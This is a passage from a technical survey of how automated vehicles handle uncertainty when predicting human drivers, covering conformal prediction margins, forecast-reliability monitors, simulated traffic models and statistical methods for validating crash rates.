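| Average error of the closest path | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| NLL (lower is better) | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Time to collision while driving | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Overall driving score (out of 1) | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The planner drove best with HAICU, even though HAICU's predicted paths were the least accurate. This is good evidence against choosing a predictor by distance error alone. Shah and colleagues attribute the result to HAICU's better calibration, but its expected calibration error was no better than Trajectron++'s, and was slightly worse for three-second forecasts (0.19 against 0.17). HAICU did have a better negative log-likelihood (NLL) and much less spread-out forecasts. NLL does not fully explain driving performance either, because the planner drove better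 with constant-velocity predictions than with Trajectron++, although the constant-velocity predictions had by far the worst NLL. Shah and colleagues note that many nuPlan scenes contain traffic moving at nearly constant speed.

Shah and colleagues also multiplied the predicted variances by factors from a quarter to five. With HAICU, the driving score was 0.77 at a factor of a third, 0.73 with no change and 0.64 at a factor of five. They conclude that HAICU was too cautious. However, the gain from shrinking the variances is small, since the unchanged version scored 0.79 in the main comparison, higher than the 0.77 here. Shrinking the variances to a quarter let the ego vehicle make more progress but cut the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds.

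Planners score higher on a benchmark of mostly ordinary scenes when they cut excess caution. The benchmark contains too few dangerous drivers to show how much harm the smaller safety margin would cause in the long run.

### One failure in a hundred million

In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021), Cheng, Murray and Burdick examine how small the stated chance of failure needs to be. If a planner guarantees safety with probability 1 − *δ* over each ten-second plan, a *δ* of 0.001 means the guarantee will fail about once every three hours. The researchers estimate from American road statistics that human drivers achieve a *δ* below 10⁻⁷, and argue that automated vehicles need 10⁻⁸ or lower. A *δ* of 10⁻⁸ means one failure in about 32 years of continuous driving.

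The planning research they reviewed fell far short of this. The lowest *δ* they could find was 0.001, in work that used bell curves to describe drivers. For other kinds of model, the lowest was 0.01 or 0.05.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how low the models' errors could get under favourable conditions. They cut the highD recordings into ten-second pieces and used the first two seconds as the driver's history. For every test case, the training data contained similar traffic in which a car had moved almost identically for those two seconds, to within about 60 cm, so the models never faced an unfamiliar situation. The researchers also gave the models the lane each driver was heading for, information that no real predictor has. They counted only errors in the next two seconds, since a real planner would have replanned by then.

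The bell curve gave accurate failure rates only down to about 0.01. Below that, it was often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four curves did not help. Its regions also became too big to plan around. Because drivers very occasionally swerve, the region meant to contain all but about one path in ten million spread into the neighbouring lanes.

Cheng and colleagues used artificial data to confirm that the shape of the curve caused the problem. They fitted a bell curve to 10,000 random points and tested it on 10 million more from the same source. It worked well when the source was a bell curve. When they added uneven noise, failures at low *δ* were about ten times as common as the model predicted, and more training data did not help.

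Quantile regression, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution, did better than the bell curve for *δ* above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that. With a million artificial training points, it was accurate down to 0.001. On both highD and the artificial data, the lowest *δ* at which it was accurate fell in proportion to the amount of data. If that trend continued to 10⁻⁸, developers would need trillions of kilometres of recordings. For comparison, all the cars and lorries in the United States drove about 5 trillion km in 2018.

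That projection goes far beyond anything highD could confirm, so the exact distance means little. The proportionality is better supported, because Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem from learning theory showing that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/*δ*, whatever the method. A few bad cases in a recording can refute a claimed error probability of 10⁻⁸, but supporting the claim would take something like 100 million relevant encounters.

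Predicting the driver's intention instead of the path has the same problem. In the earlier example, a yielding driver was seven times as likely as a non-yielding one to slow in a given second, so each second of slowing divides the odds of a refusal by seven. Starting from 20%, the estimated probability of a refusal takes nine seconds of slowing to fall below 10⁻⁸, even if each second counts as independent evidence, and the merge allows about two seconds.

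### Does a wrong forecast mean a crash?

One objection is that 10⁻⁸ is the wrong standard for a predictor. A driver can leave the predicted region without hitting anyone. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), which deals with robot arms, makes the distinction explicit:

P(dangerous contact) = P(prediction fails) × P(contact, given that it fails)

If only one failed forecast in 100,000 led to a crash, a predictor with *δ* = 0.001 would be good enough for 10⁻⁸. This objection is sound, but someone then has to measure the fraction of failed forecasts that lead to a crash. The robot researchers measured it by replaying failed predictions with the person at random positions around the arm. A car's position relative to other drivers is not random, because the planner looks for the quickest path that stays just outside the predicted region. A driver who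 leaves that region may well end up where the automated car is.

Another possible reply is to use redundant components. Engineers rarely require a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ from any one component, because two independent components that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues accept this argument for sensors but not for forecasts of human behaviour, because a second predictor, like a second copy of the planner, would probably make the same mistakes as the first.

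One proposal replaces some of the probabilities with rules of interaction, called contracts. For example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then speed up to hit it. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), this approach fails when people break the rules.

Later research has addressed parts of the problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues modeled the shape of the tails by fitting a slowly declining curve to driving data. Other researchers have used conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about shape.

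### A region with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes any predictor and adds a margin based on its past errors. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set out the usual procedure. For the merge, it could work like this:

1. Collect recordings of *K* similar merges that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each one, measure the distance between where the predictor put the other car after four seconds and where it really was.
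3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a miss rate *δ*, and take the error at position (*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*) in the list, rounded up.
5. In a new merge, draw a region with that radius around the predicted position.

Suppose there are 99 recordings and *δ* is 10%. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th smallest error is, say, 9 m. At a predicted constant speed of 28 m/s, the front of the human driver's car would be 112 m further on after four seconds, so the region runs from 103 to 121 m. The ego's rear bumper will be at 130 m, 9 m beyond the region.

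The new car will then be inside the region with a probability of at least 90%. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning the new merge's error is as likely as any of the old ones to hold any given rank. With 100 merges in all, the new error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors and even for a poor predictor, although a worse predictor produces a larger region.

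The list has to be long enough, though. The position in step 4 must not exceed *K*, or there is no error to look up and the region becomes infinite. So

(*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*) ≤ *K*, which gives *K* ≥ 1/*δ* − 1

A miss rate of 0.001 needs at least 999 recorded merges, and 10⁻⁸ needs about 100 million. With only the minimum number of merges, the prediction region depends on the largest error in the recordings.

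In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) get past this limit by extrapolating. They fit a standard extreme-value curve to the largest errors and read the margin off it. The margin depends heavily on the shape parameter *ξ*, which sets how fast the curve declines. Suppose the fit starts at the worst 1% of errors and has a scale of 1 m. Extending it until the probability of a larger error is 10⁻⁸ adds 14 m to the margin if *ξ* is 0, 30 m if it is 0.1 and 74 m if it is 0.2. To reduce the risk of too small a margin, they use the upper end of a confidence interval. They tested the method on river floods, not on traffic. Its guarantee also depends on an assumption about the tail, which removes part of the appeal of conformal prediction.

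### What the 90% does not promise

The guarantee holds only on average across drivers. Suppose 10% of drivers speed up at 1.5 m/s² when the ego begins to merge. After four seconds they are at 124 m, outside the region, with the ego only 6 m ahead. If everyone else stays inside, the region has the promised 90% coverage even though it misses all the drivers who make the merge dangerous. Pasche and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee the stated coverage for each kind of case separately without further assumptions.

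Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over possible sets of recordings, but a developer has only one set. With 99 recordings and a target miss rate of 10%, the true coverage typically lies between about 84% and 96%, depending on which merges were recorded. With 999 recordings, it lies between about 88% and 92%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on driving data over 1,000 random splits. The standard procedure averaged 90% coverage, but too many individual sets fell short. Stricter versions fixed this by drawing somewhat larger prediction regions.

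### When the next merge is unlike the recorded ones

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in traffic. A car that makes ten forecasts a second produces 999 of them in under two minutes, but they all come from the same few drivers, so they do not count as 999 separate cases. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) therefore treats a whole driving session as one case and uses its worst error. Counted this way, a miss rate of 0.001 requires 999 sessions.

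Chang and Ahmed also calibrate what a planner most needs to know, the distance the ego vehicle will actually keep from other vehicles on its chosen path. They define the error as planned clearance minus actual clearance. To reach the 90% target, they had to subtract 1.43 m from the planned clearance when the planner used a single forecast, but only 0.03 m when it used the average of the worst sampled futures. The share of plans they could certify as collision-free rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. In 300 nuPlan sessions, the certified clearance held 93.3% to 96.7% of the time. However, each session supplied only one plan, so the study did not test the part of the method that handles many related forecasts.

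A shift in the traffic also breaks the condition. For example, prediction errors recorded on straight roads are a poor guide to the errors for turning cars. The *Unified Perspective* paper tested such shifts, and a corrected procedure brought average coverage back to 90.5%. This kind of correction requires information about how the new traffic differs from the old, which a developer may not have on the first day in a new city.

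The ego vehicle also causes a shift when its own driving changes. Suppose developers record merges with a bold planner, calculate a 9 m margin from the prediction errors, and give it to the planner. The ego now merges later and more gently, other drivers respond differently, and the recorded errors no longer apply. Binny and Dixit measured this effect in simulations of small vehicles crossing a circle. With two vehicles and a target miss rate of 15%, a margin calculated just once had a miss rate of 0.3%, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles that all used such margins and a target of 10%, the miss rate was 40.4%.

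Their remedy is to repeat the calibration by running the new planner, recording what happens, recalculating the margin, moving most of the way towards the new value, and continuing until the margin settles. With three vehicles, this took four rounds and brought the miss rate down to 11.0%, or 7.1% if they also retrained the predictor. Without retraining, the margin did not stay settled when they ran the procedure for longer. When they calculated the margin only once, collisions occurred in just 2.3% of runs despite the many misses, which supports the view that most wrong forecasts are harmless.

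During those rounds, the vehicle drives with margins that nobody has yet confirmed. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for each change of plan:

new margin = latest calibrated margin + *β* × (size of the change in the ego's plan)

The factor *β* is a limit on how much other people's movements can change when the ego vehicle's plan changes. In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout when the method allowed for this change. Without that allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. A margin calculated only once also lost nearly all its coverage.

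The method has to start from a margin that is already safe, and it needs a value for *β*. These requirements are reasonable for a simulated pedestrian who drifts smoothly away from the car. But a driver deciding whether to yield may accelerate instead of braking if the ego vehicle moves slightly more boldly. A *β* large enough to cover that change could make the margin too wide for any merge.

### Signs of an unfamiliar driver

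Calibration before deployment cannot cover every driver, so developers also want a warning during driving when a forecast is unreliable. One warning sign is disagreement among separately trained models (an ensemble), the measure of epistemic uncertainty described earlier. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

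Disagreement among the models is only a rough guide to uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, the regions from both methods needed a conformal correction before they contained close to 95% of the true positions. A more serious failure is confident agreement, which can occur when all the models lack the same training examples. If the training recordings contain almost no drivers who speed up to close a gap, every model in the group may give that response a 2% chance.

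The predictor's recent errors are another source of information about uncertainty. In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) measured how unpredictable each nearby driver was by averaging the difference between the car's position and where a standard predictor had expected it over the previous 0.2 seconds. They fitted two models of human lane changes, one with this measure and one without. The model with the measure came 1% to 14% closer to what people did in the test data. It also kept further away from a car that zigzagged. The improvement is modest, and the highD part of the test had only eight lane changes, but the result suggests that human drivers give erratic cars more room.

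Prediction error depends on what the driver does rather than on how well several models agree, but it shows up late. If the other driver in a merge starts to accelerate at 1.5 m/s², their car is only 3 cm ahead of a constant-speed forecast after 0.2 seconds, which is too little for most trackers to detect, and 75 cm ahead after one second. A driver who will refuse to yield may also match the forecast until the automated vehicle begins to move over.

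Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, argue that engineers should treat uncertainty estimates like any other fault detector. They discuss object detection, but the same steps apply to predicting what human drivers will do. Engineers first define the faults that matter, then measure how many of them the detector catches, and design the reaction to a detected fault separately.

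Suppose the predictor is badly wrong about the other driver in 10 merges out of 1,000, and an alarm detects six of these errors and misses four. If the alarm also sounds in 5% of the other 990 merges, it produces about 50 false alarms. If the car's reaction to an alarm is itself dangerous, it would then do more harm than good.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

The mildest reaction is to widen the margins. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a system that tracks its confidence in the predictor and increases the spread of the forecast as confidence falls. If the forecast position of the human's car after four seconds has a standard deviation of 4 m, and the planner keeps clear of two standard deviations, the margin takes up 8 m of the 18 m gap. If falling confidence doubles the standard deviation, the margin takes up 16 m, and the ego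 will probably stay in its lane. If that was a false alarm, the ego has only missed a chance to change lanes.

Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, tested a related reaction, in which the planner gradually stops relying on its learned predictor. The traffic part of the planner's cost becomes

*ω* × (cost using the learned predictor) + (1 − *ω*) × (cost assuming constant velocity)

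The weight *ω* depends on *d*, an average of the predictor's recent errors in which more likely paths count more. Apart from some smoothing over time, *ω* = 2 / (1 + e^*d*), so it is 1 when there is no error, 0.54 when *d* is 1 and 0.24 when *d* is 2.

The experiments compared the planner with and without this monitor in simulated overtaking, junction and city scenes. Each run continued after a crash, so one run could include several crashes.

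| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 144 | 720 |
| Average crashes per run | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Runs without a crash | 36% | 51% |
| Average progress along the route | 72.6% | 73.0% |

The reduction in crashes is too large to be chance, and the monitor did not reduce progress. But about half the runs still included a crash, so the study is evidence that the monitor improves a weak planner, not that it is a sufficient safeguard. Ullrich and colleagues also did not test a planner that always assumed constant velocity. That assumption beat a learned predictor in the nuPlan study, so some of the benefit may come from the fallback itself rather than from switching to it at the right times.

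The monitor also has one weight for all surrounding traffic, so in a city scene with dozens of predictable cars, a single erratic driver barely changes the average. A monitor for the merge would need a separate weight for the driver behind.

Slowing down is a stronger reaction, and its value depends on timing. Before the ego vehicle starts to change lanes, slowing down lets the other car pass and delays the ego vehicle by a few seconds. Once the ego vehicle has crossed the lane line, braking no longer gets it out of the other car's way. If an alarm occurs then, it is better for the ego vehicle to return to its old lane if that lane is still free, and otherwise to hold its speed.

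Seeking a minimal risk condition makes little sense when the forecasts fail for only one odd driver, who will be gone in half a minute. It makes more sense when they fail for most of the cars nearby, for example where police are directing traffic around an accident. The ego vehicle may then have to cross a lane to reach the shoulder, and it can't rely on the failing predictor to do so. It needs another way to judge a gap, such as the fixed limits of RSS.

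## Testing a planner against simulated human drivers

However well a planner allows for uncertain forecasts, someone still has to show that the vehicle is safe. The most direct way is to drive it and count the deaths. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the test must last long enough that a rate of *r* would leave only a 5% chance of no deaths:

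e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, which gives *T* ≈ 3/*r*

Showing that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a figure from European law, takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 47 million hours.

A vehicle with half the permitted death rate would also probably fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death.

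Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, made this argument well known. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a rate no higher than that, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at an average of 25 mph. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

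*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that calculation assumes no deaths and needs no bell curve. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test an injury rate. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

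Large fleets can cover these distances, but only once they are on public roads. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other evidence, and much of it comes from simulation.

### Three kinds of simulated traffic

A planner's results in simulation depend on what controls the other cars. Many researchers use the nuPlan benchmark, which contains about 1,300 hours of recorded driving from four cities. Each test starts from a recorded moment, gives the planner control of the ego vehicle and runs for 15 seconds. The score runs from 0 to 100 and, as in Zhao and Soatto's tests, falls to zero if the planner causes a collision or drives off the road.

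Testing a planner against simulated human drivers is a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. Comparing the planner's path with the one a human driver took in a recording gives very different results. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a planner that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) scored 0.30 out of 1 for matching the human driver but 0.76 for driving among reacting traffic. A neural network scored 0.52 for matching the human driver and 0.46 for driving among reacting traffic.

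*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes three kinds of traffic for these tests. In the simplest, every other car repeats its recorded path whatever the ego does. Suppose that in the recording of the merge, the car in the ego's place waited and the human drove past at 28 m/s. If the planner merges, the replayed car hits the ego from behind, although a real driver would probably have braked. The opposite error occurs if the recorded driver slowed down to let someone in, because the replayed car then slows down for every planner, including one that cuts in aggressively.

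The second kind of traffic follows the IDM, which reacts only to the car ahead in its own lane. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out that such drivers ignore another car's attempt to change lanes, then brake too hard if it moves over anyway. This rewards a planner that forces its way in, because the simulated drivers always make room afterwards. A planner that drifts towards the line and waits for other drivers to cooperate never gets a response, so it appears too cautious.

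The third kind is learned agents, such as SMART, the imitation model mentioned earlier. SMART divides movement into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece much as a language model predicts the next word. It takes all nearby traffic into account, so it can react to a car in the next lane. But to make their tests repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had every SMART driver take the most probable next movement. If 80% of real drivers yield in some situation and 20% refuse, a simulated driver that always does the most likely thing will yield every time.

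### Changing only the traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues ran thirteen planners on nuPlan twice, first among drivers simulated by the rule-based IDM and then among drivers simulated by SMART, a learned model. In 1,090 mostly ordinary scenes, twelve of the planners scored lower with SMART drivers and the other scored the same. Planners trained by imitation lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. In 280 harder scenes, the imitation-trained planners lost 2.8 points on average and the rule-based planners lost 4.5.

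Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are, because IDM drivers leave large gaps and yield early. However, several planners did better among SMART drivers when changing lanes or starting a turn, because those drivers could respond to a car beside them. Testing in IDM traffic can therefore overstate a planner's performance in some kinds of scene and understate it in others.

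Scores changed most for lane changes in dense traffic. The planner in *CaRL* (2025), which had trained among IDM drivers, was the best overall in both IDM and SMART traffic, but its score on these lane changes fell from 66 to 29 when SMART rather than IDM controlled the other cars. That comparison covers only ten scenes, so a single scene can change the score by up to ten points.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) made a similar change, replacing the IDM with a diffusion model, but reached a different result. The table compares the two studies on the harder scenes.

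| Planner | IDM traffic, Hagedorn | SMART traffic, Hagedorn | IDM traffic, Peng | Diffusion traffic, Peng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two studies' scores agree to within about a point when the traffic follows the IDM, so the learned traffic must account for most of the disagreement. The rule-based PDM-Closed remains well ahead of both imitation planners in SMART traffic but falls behind both in diffusion traffic.

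Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners, and that the IDM had hidden those planners' ability to interact. But the recorded human path, in the last row of the table, scores 86 even though it cannot react to other cars. It scores well only if they behave much as they did in the recording, which suggests that the diffusion traffic stayed close to the recording. The simulation helps keep it there, because the model drives only the cars most relevant to the ego and the rest replay their recorded paths. That would benefit planners trained to copy the recordings, whether or not they are better at dealing with people.

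### How Waymo scores realism

A developer who has to choose between two learned traffic models needs some measure of which is more realistic. The usual one comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, introduced as the first public competition of its kind. Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains the procedure:

1. The simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and a map.
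2. It produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds.
3. Software measures each road user's speed, acceleration and turning, its distance and time to collision with others, and whether it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light.
4. For each measure, the 32 versions form a histogram, which gives a probability for what the road user did in the recording.
5. A weighted average of these probabilities gives the realism score.

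*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists realism scores under the 2025 rules. Traffic that holds a constant velocity scores 0.399, the recordings score 0.833, and SMART-R1, a successor to SMART, scores 0.7855. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own simulator and 0.7857 for the one in *RLFTSim* (2026), which used the realism score as a training reward. The three simulators' scores are within 0.001 of each other. Waymo's *Challenges* says the company is holding no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

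In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse argues that small gains near the top of the leaderboard may not mean more human-like driving. Collisions and leaving the road make up half the score, but in a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% included leaving the road, nearly all probably because of labelling mistakes. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who copied the recorded people exactly but never crashed or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36.

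The score also depends little on how often or when a simulated driver crashes. In Cornelisse's tests, one collision in each of the 32 versions cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but collisions at every moment of a single version hardly changed it.

A higher realism score does not always mean fewer collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues found that SMART scored 0.755 for realism and their self-play planner scored 0.725, but SMART collided more often. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that Waymo's protocol concentrates on selected road users, and recommends also checking everyone who moves in the scene.

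### Whether the scores cover rare drivers

A simulator can get a high realism score while leaving out rare driving styles, and averaging the score over recordings may even favour simulators that do. Suppose the score measures only whether the driver in the merge yields, and 80% of real drivers do. An accurate simulator has the driver yield in 80% of its versions of the merge. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the recordings in which the driver yielded and 0.2 to the others, so its average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A simulator in which every driver yields gives probabilities of 1 and 0, so its average is 0.80.

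The real calculation uses many measures and adds a little probability to empty parts of the histogram, but it still averages probabilities. Averaging their logarithms across scenes instead would reverse the ranking, because that method very heavily penalizes giving a real event a probability close to zero.

Simulators that let engineers choose a driving style tend to score lower. Lu and colleagues describe each simulated driver with four numbers, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. They infer these numbers from recordings, and an engineer can then adjust them. Their simulator scores 0.7145. In an early version, requesting lower speed made 76% of the vehicles stall. The final version avoids this and keeps vehicles at about 95% of their recorded speed. None of the four numbers represents readiness to yield, which matters most in the merge.

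Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested planners against eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. As in Gigaflow, one network produces all three styles, depending on its reward weights. The table shows scores out of 100 in 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal.

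| Traffic | PDM-Closed (rules) | Self-play planner | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| IDM | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| SMART | 30.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| Copies of the self-play planner | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Aggressive | 34.0 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Normal | 29.6 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Cautious | 16.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Mixture of the three styles | 24.6 | 51.5 | 56.7 |

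All three planners did better among aggressive drivers than among cautious ones. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that cautious cars block a planner that cannot negotiate. These results therefore reflect the planners' progress along the road as well as danger, and do not show that aggressive drivers are safer to meet.

The three styles score 0.65 to 0.68 for realism in these scenes, compared with 0.74 for SMART. Testing a planner against them can show whether it depends on one kind of driver, but not how often it would crash, because nobody has measured how many real drivers resemble each style.

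### Adding up risk scenario by scenario

A crash rate requires two numbers for each kind of encounter, how often it happens and how likely it is to cause harm. The total is

risk per hour = *E*₁*P*₁ + *E*₂*P*₂ + …

where *Eᵢ* is the exposure, meaning how many times per hour the vehicle meets scenario *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the probability of harm each time. Recordings supply the exposures. Simulation supplies the chance of a crash and the impact speed, and injury statistics convert these into a chance of death.

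Suppose the ego vehicle merges five times an hour and the other driver refuses in one merge out of five.

| Scenario | Times per hour | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 4 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Driver holds speed | 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Driver speeds up | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All merges | 5 | | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Merges alone use up 72% of a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for all driving. Drivers who speed up account for one merge in fifty but more than two thirds of the risk from merges. If these drivers are twice as common as estimated from the recordings, and correspondingly fewer drivers hold their speed, the risk from merges rises to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which exceeds the limit for all driving.

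The method needs much less driving than a direct count of deaths, because recordings of a few thousand merges can show roughly how often drivers speed up. However, the total leaves out the risk from any scenario missing from the list. The result also depends on how developers group encounters. If they combine all refusals into one scenario and simulate only drivers who hold their speed, the total falls to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

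### Making rare drivers common

Even in simulation, waiting for rare behaviour wastes most of the runs. Importance sampling makes rare behaviour common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of behaviour *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash probability from *n* runs is

(1/*n*) × [*c*₁*f*(*x*₁)/*q*(*x*₁) + *c*₂*f*(*x*₂)/*q*(*x*₂) + …]

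where *cᵢ* is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 if not. The ratio *f*/*q* is the weight of the run. The average comes out right as long as the test includes every behaviour that could cause a crash.

Suppose one driver in 1,000 accelerates hard as the automated car moves over, 10% of those merges end in a crash, and no other merges do. The true crash probability is then 1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation needs about 250,000 merges, including about 25 crashes, to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 20%. If half of the simulated drivers accelerate hard instead, each of their runs is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, about 50 end in a crash, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 1 in 10,000, which matches the true probability. This method needs about 475 runs to reach the same standard error, roughly 1/500 as many as ordinary simulation.

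The correction is only as accurate as *f*. If three drivers in 1,000 accelerate hard on real roads, the estimate will be three times too low, and adding more runs will not fix this.

Long encounters can also make the average unreliable, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. Suppose a driver makes twenty decisions in a row, and the test raises the chance of a hostile choice from 20% to 40% each time. A run with twenty hostile choices has a weight of about one in a million, and a run with none has a weight of about 315. A few heavily weighted runs can then dominate the average.

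One way to speed up testing is to change the simulated drivers' behaviour only at critical moments. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Starting from a model of ordinary driving, they trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a hostile move. Because most driving is uneventful, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

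That figure compares how quickly the method and ordinary testing reach a stable estimate in the same simulated traffic. It doesn't measure whether the model of ordinary driving contains the right number of drivers who refuse to yield. Hostile drivers trained to expose one planner's weaknesses may also be less efficient at testing another.

### Looking for failures instead of rates

Adversarial testing searches for driver behaviour that makes the planner fail, without estimating how common that behaviour is. Zhao and Soatto describe several ways to do this, including random search, reinforcement learning and pushing a diffusion model towards collisions, which they also do inside their own planner. Engineers can then study each failure and change the planner.

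The adversary needs limits because some attacks cause crashes that no planner can prevent. For example, the ego vehicle may have to brake while the driver behind accelerates into it. Tee and colleagues therefore argue for testing against the worst realistic response, such as a driver who reacts too slowly, instead of the worst physically possible one. But recordings contain few examples of such responses, so deciding which ones are realistic is partly a matter of judgement.

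A planner may still have many failures after a developer fixes the ones a search has found. Zhao and Soatto warn that a planner improved with a prepared set of hostile scenes may still fail in scenes outside that set. A developer can partly check for remaining failures by repeating the search with a different method after each fix.

Test traffic can also come from a world model, a network that learns from recordings how a whole scene develops, so engineers do not have to write rules for each driver. *AutoWorld* uses one to drive traffic on nuPlan and reports a collision rate of 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method. Real drivers still crash far less often. This traffic can expose a planner to varied situations, but the simulated crashes will include many that no human driver would have caused.

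### What validates the simulator

Errors of this kind limit the crash rates a simulator can measure. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the ego vehicle collided in 1.45% of eight-second runs with their diffusion traffic and in 1.53% with replayed recorded traffic. The scenes were deliberately difficult, but 1.45% still means a collision about every nine minutes. A simulator with that many collisions can help rank planners, but it cannot confirm a rate of one death in 10 million hours.

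Peng and colleagues also compared how often cars came close to colliding. Times to collision were longer in IDM traffic than in real traffic, while those in their diffusion traffic were much closer to the recordings. This comparison is a better check than average distance from a recorded path, because near misses are more relevant to crashes than ordinary driving is.

The most useful check for the merge would compare how simulated and real drivers respond when a car moves in ahead of them. Cornelisse likewise recommends measuring how people accept gaps, yield and negotiate. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would fail such a check because its simulated drivers brake far too hard after a cut-in.

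Rare behaviour is much harder to check. If one driver in 1,000 accelerates hard, estimating that share with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 25,000 recorded merges, which a large fleet can collect. But only about 25 of those merges would involve a driver who accelerates hard. That is too few to show how such drivers react in the last second before a crash, and the estimated chance of harm depends on that reaction. People may also treat an automated car differently from the human-driven cars in the recordings, so the merges should ideally involve the ego vehicle itself.

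### When the planner and the traffic share a driver model

Testing in simulation can miss a planner's errors when the simulator shares them. Suppose the planner's predictor and the simulated drivers both learn from recordings in which only 5% of drivers refuse to yield, while the true figure is 20%. The predictor looks perfectly calibrated in simulation because it predicts a 5% refusal rate and 5% of the simulated drivers refuse. On the road, the automated vehicle meets four times as many refusals as predicted.

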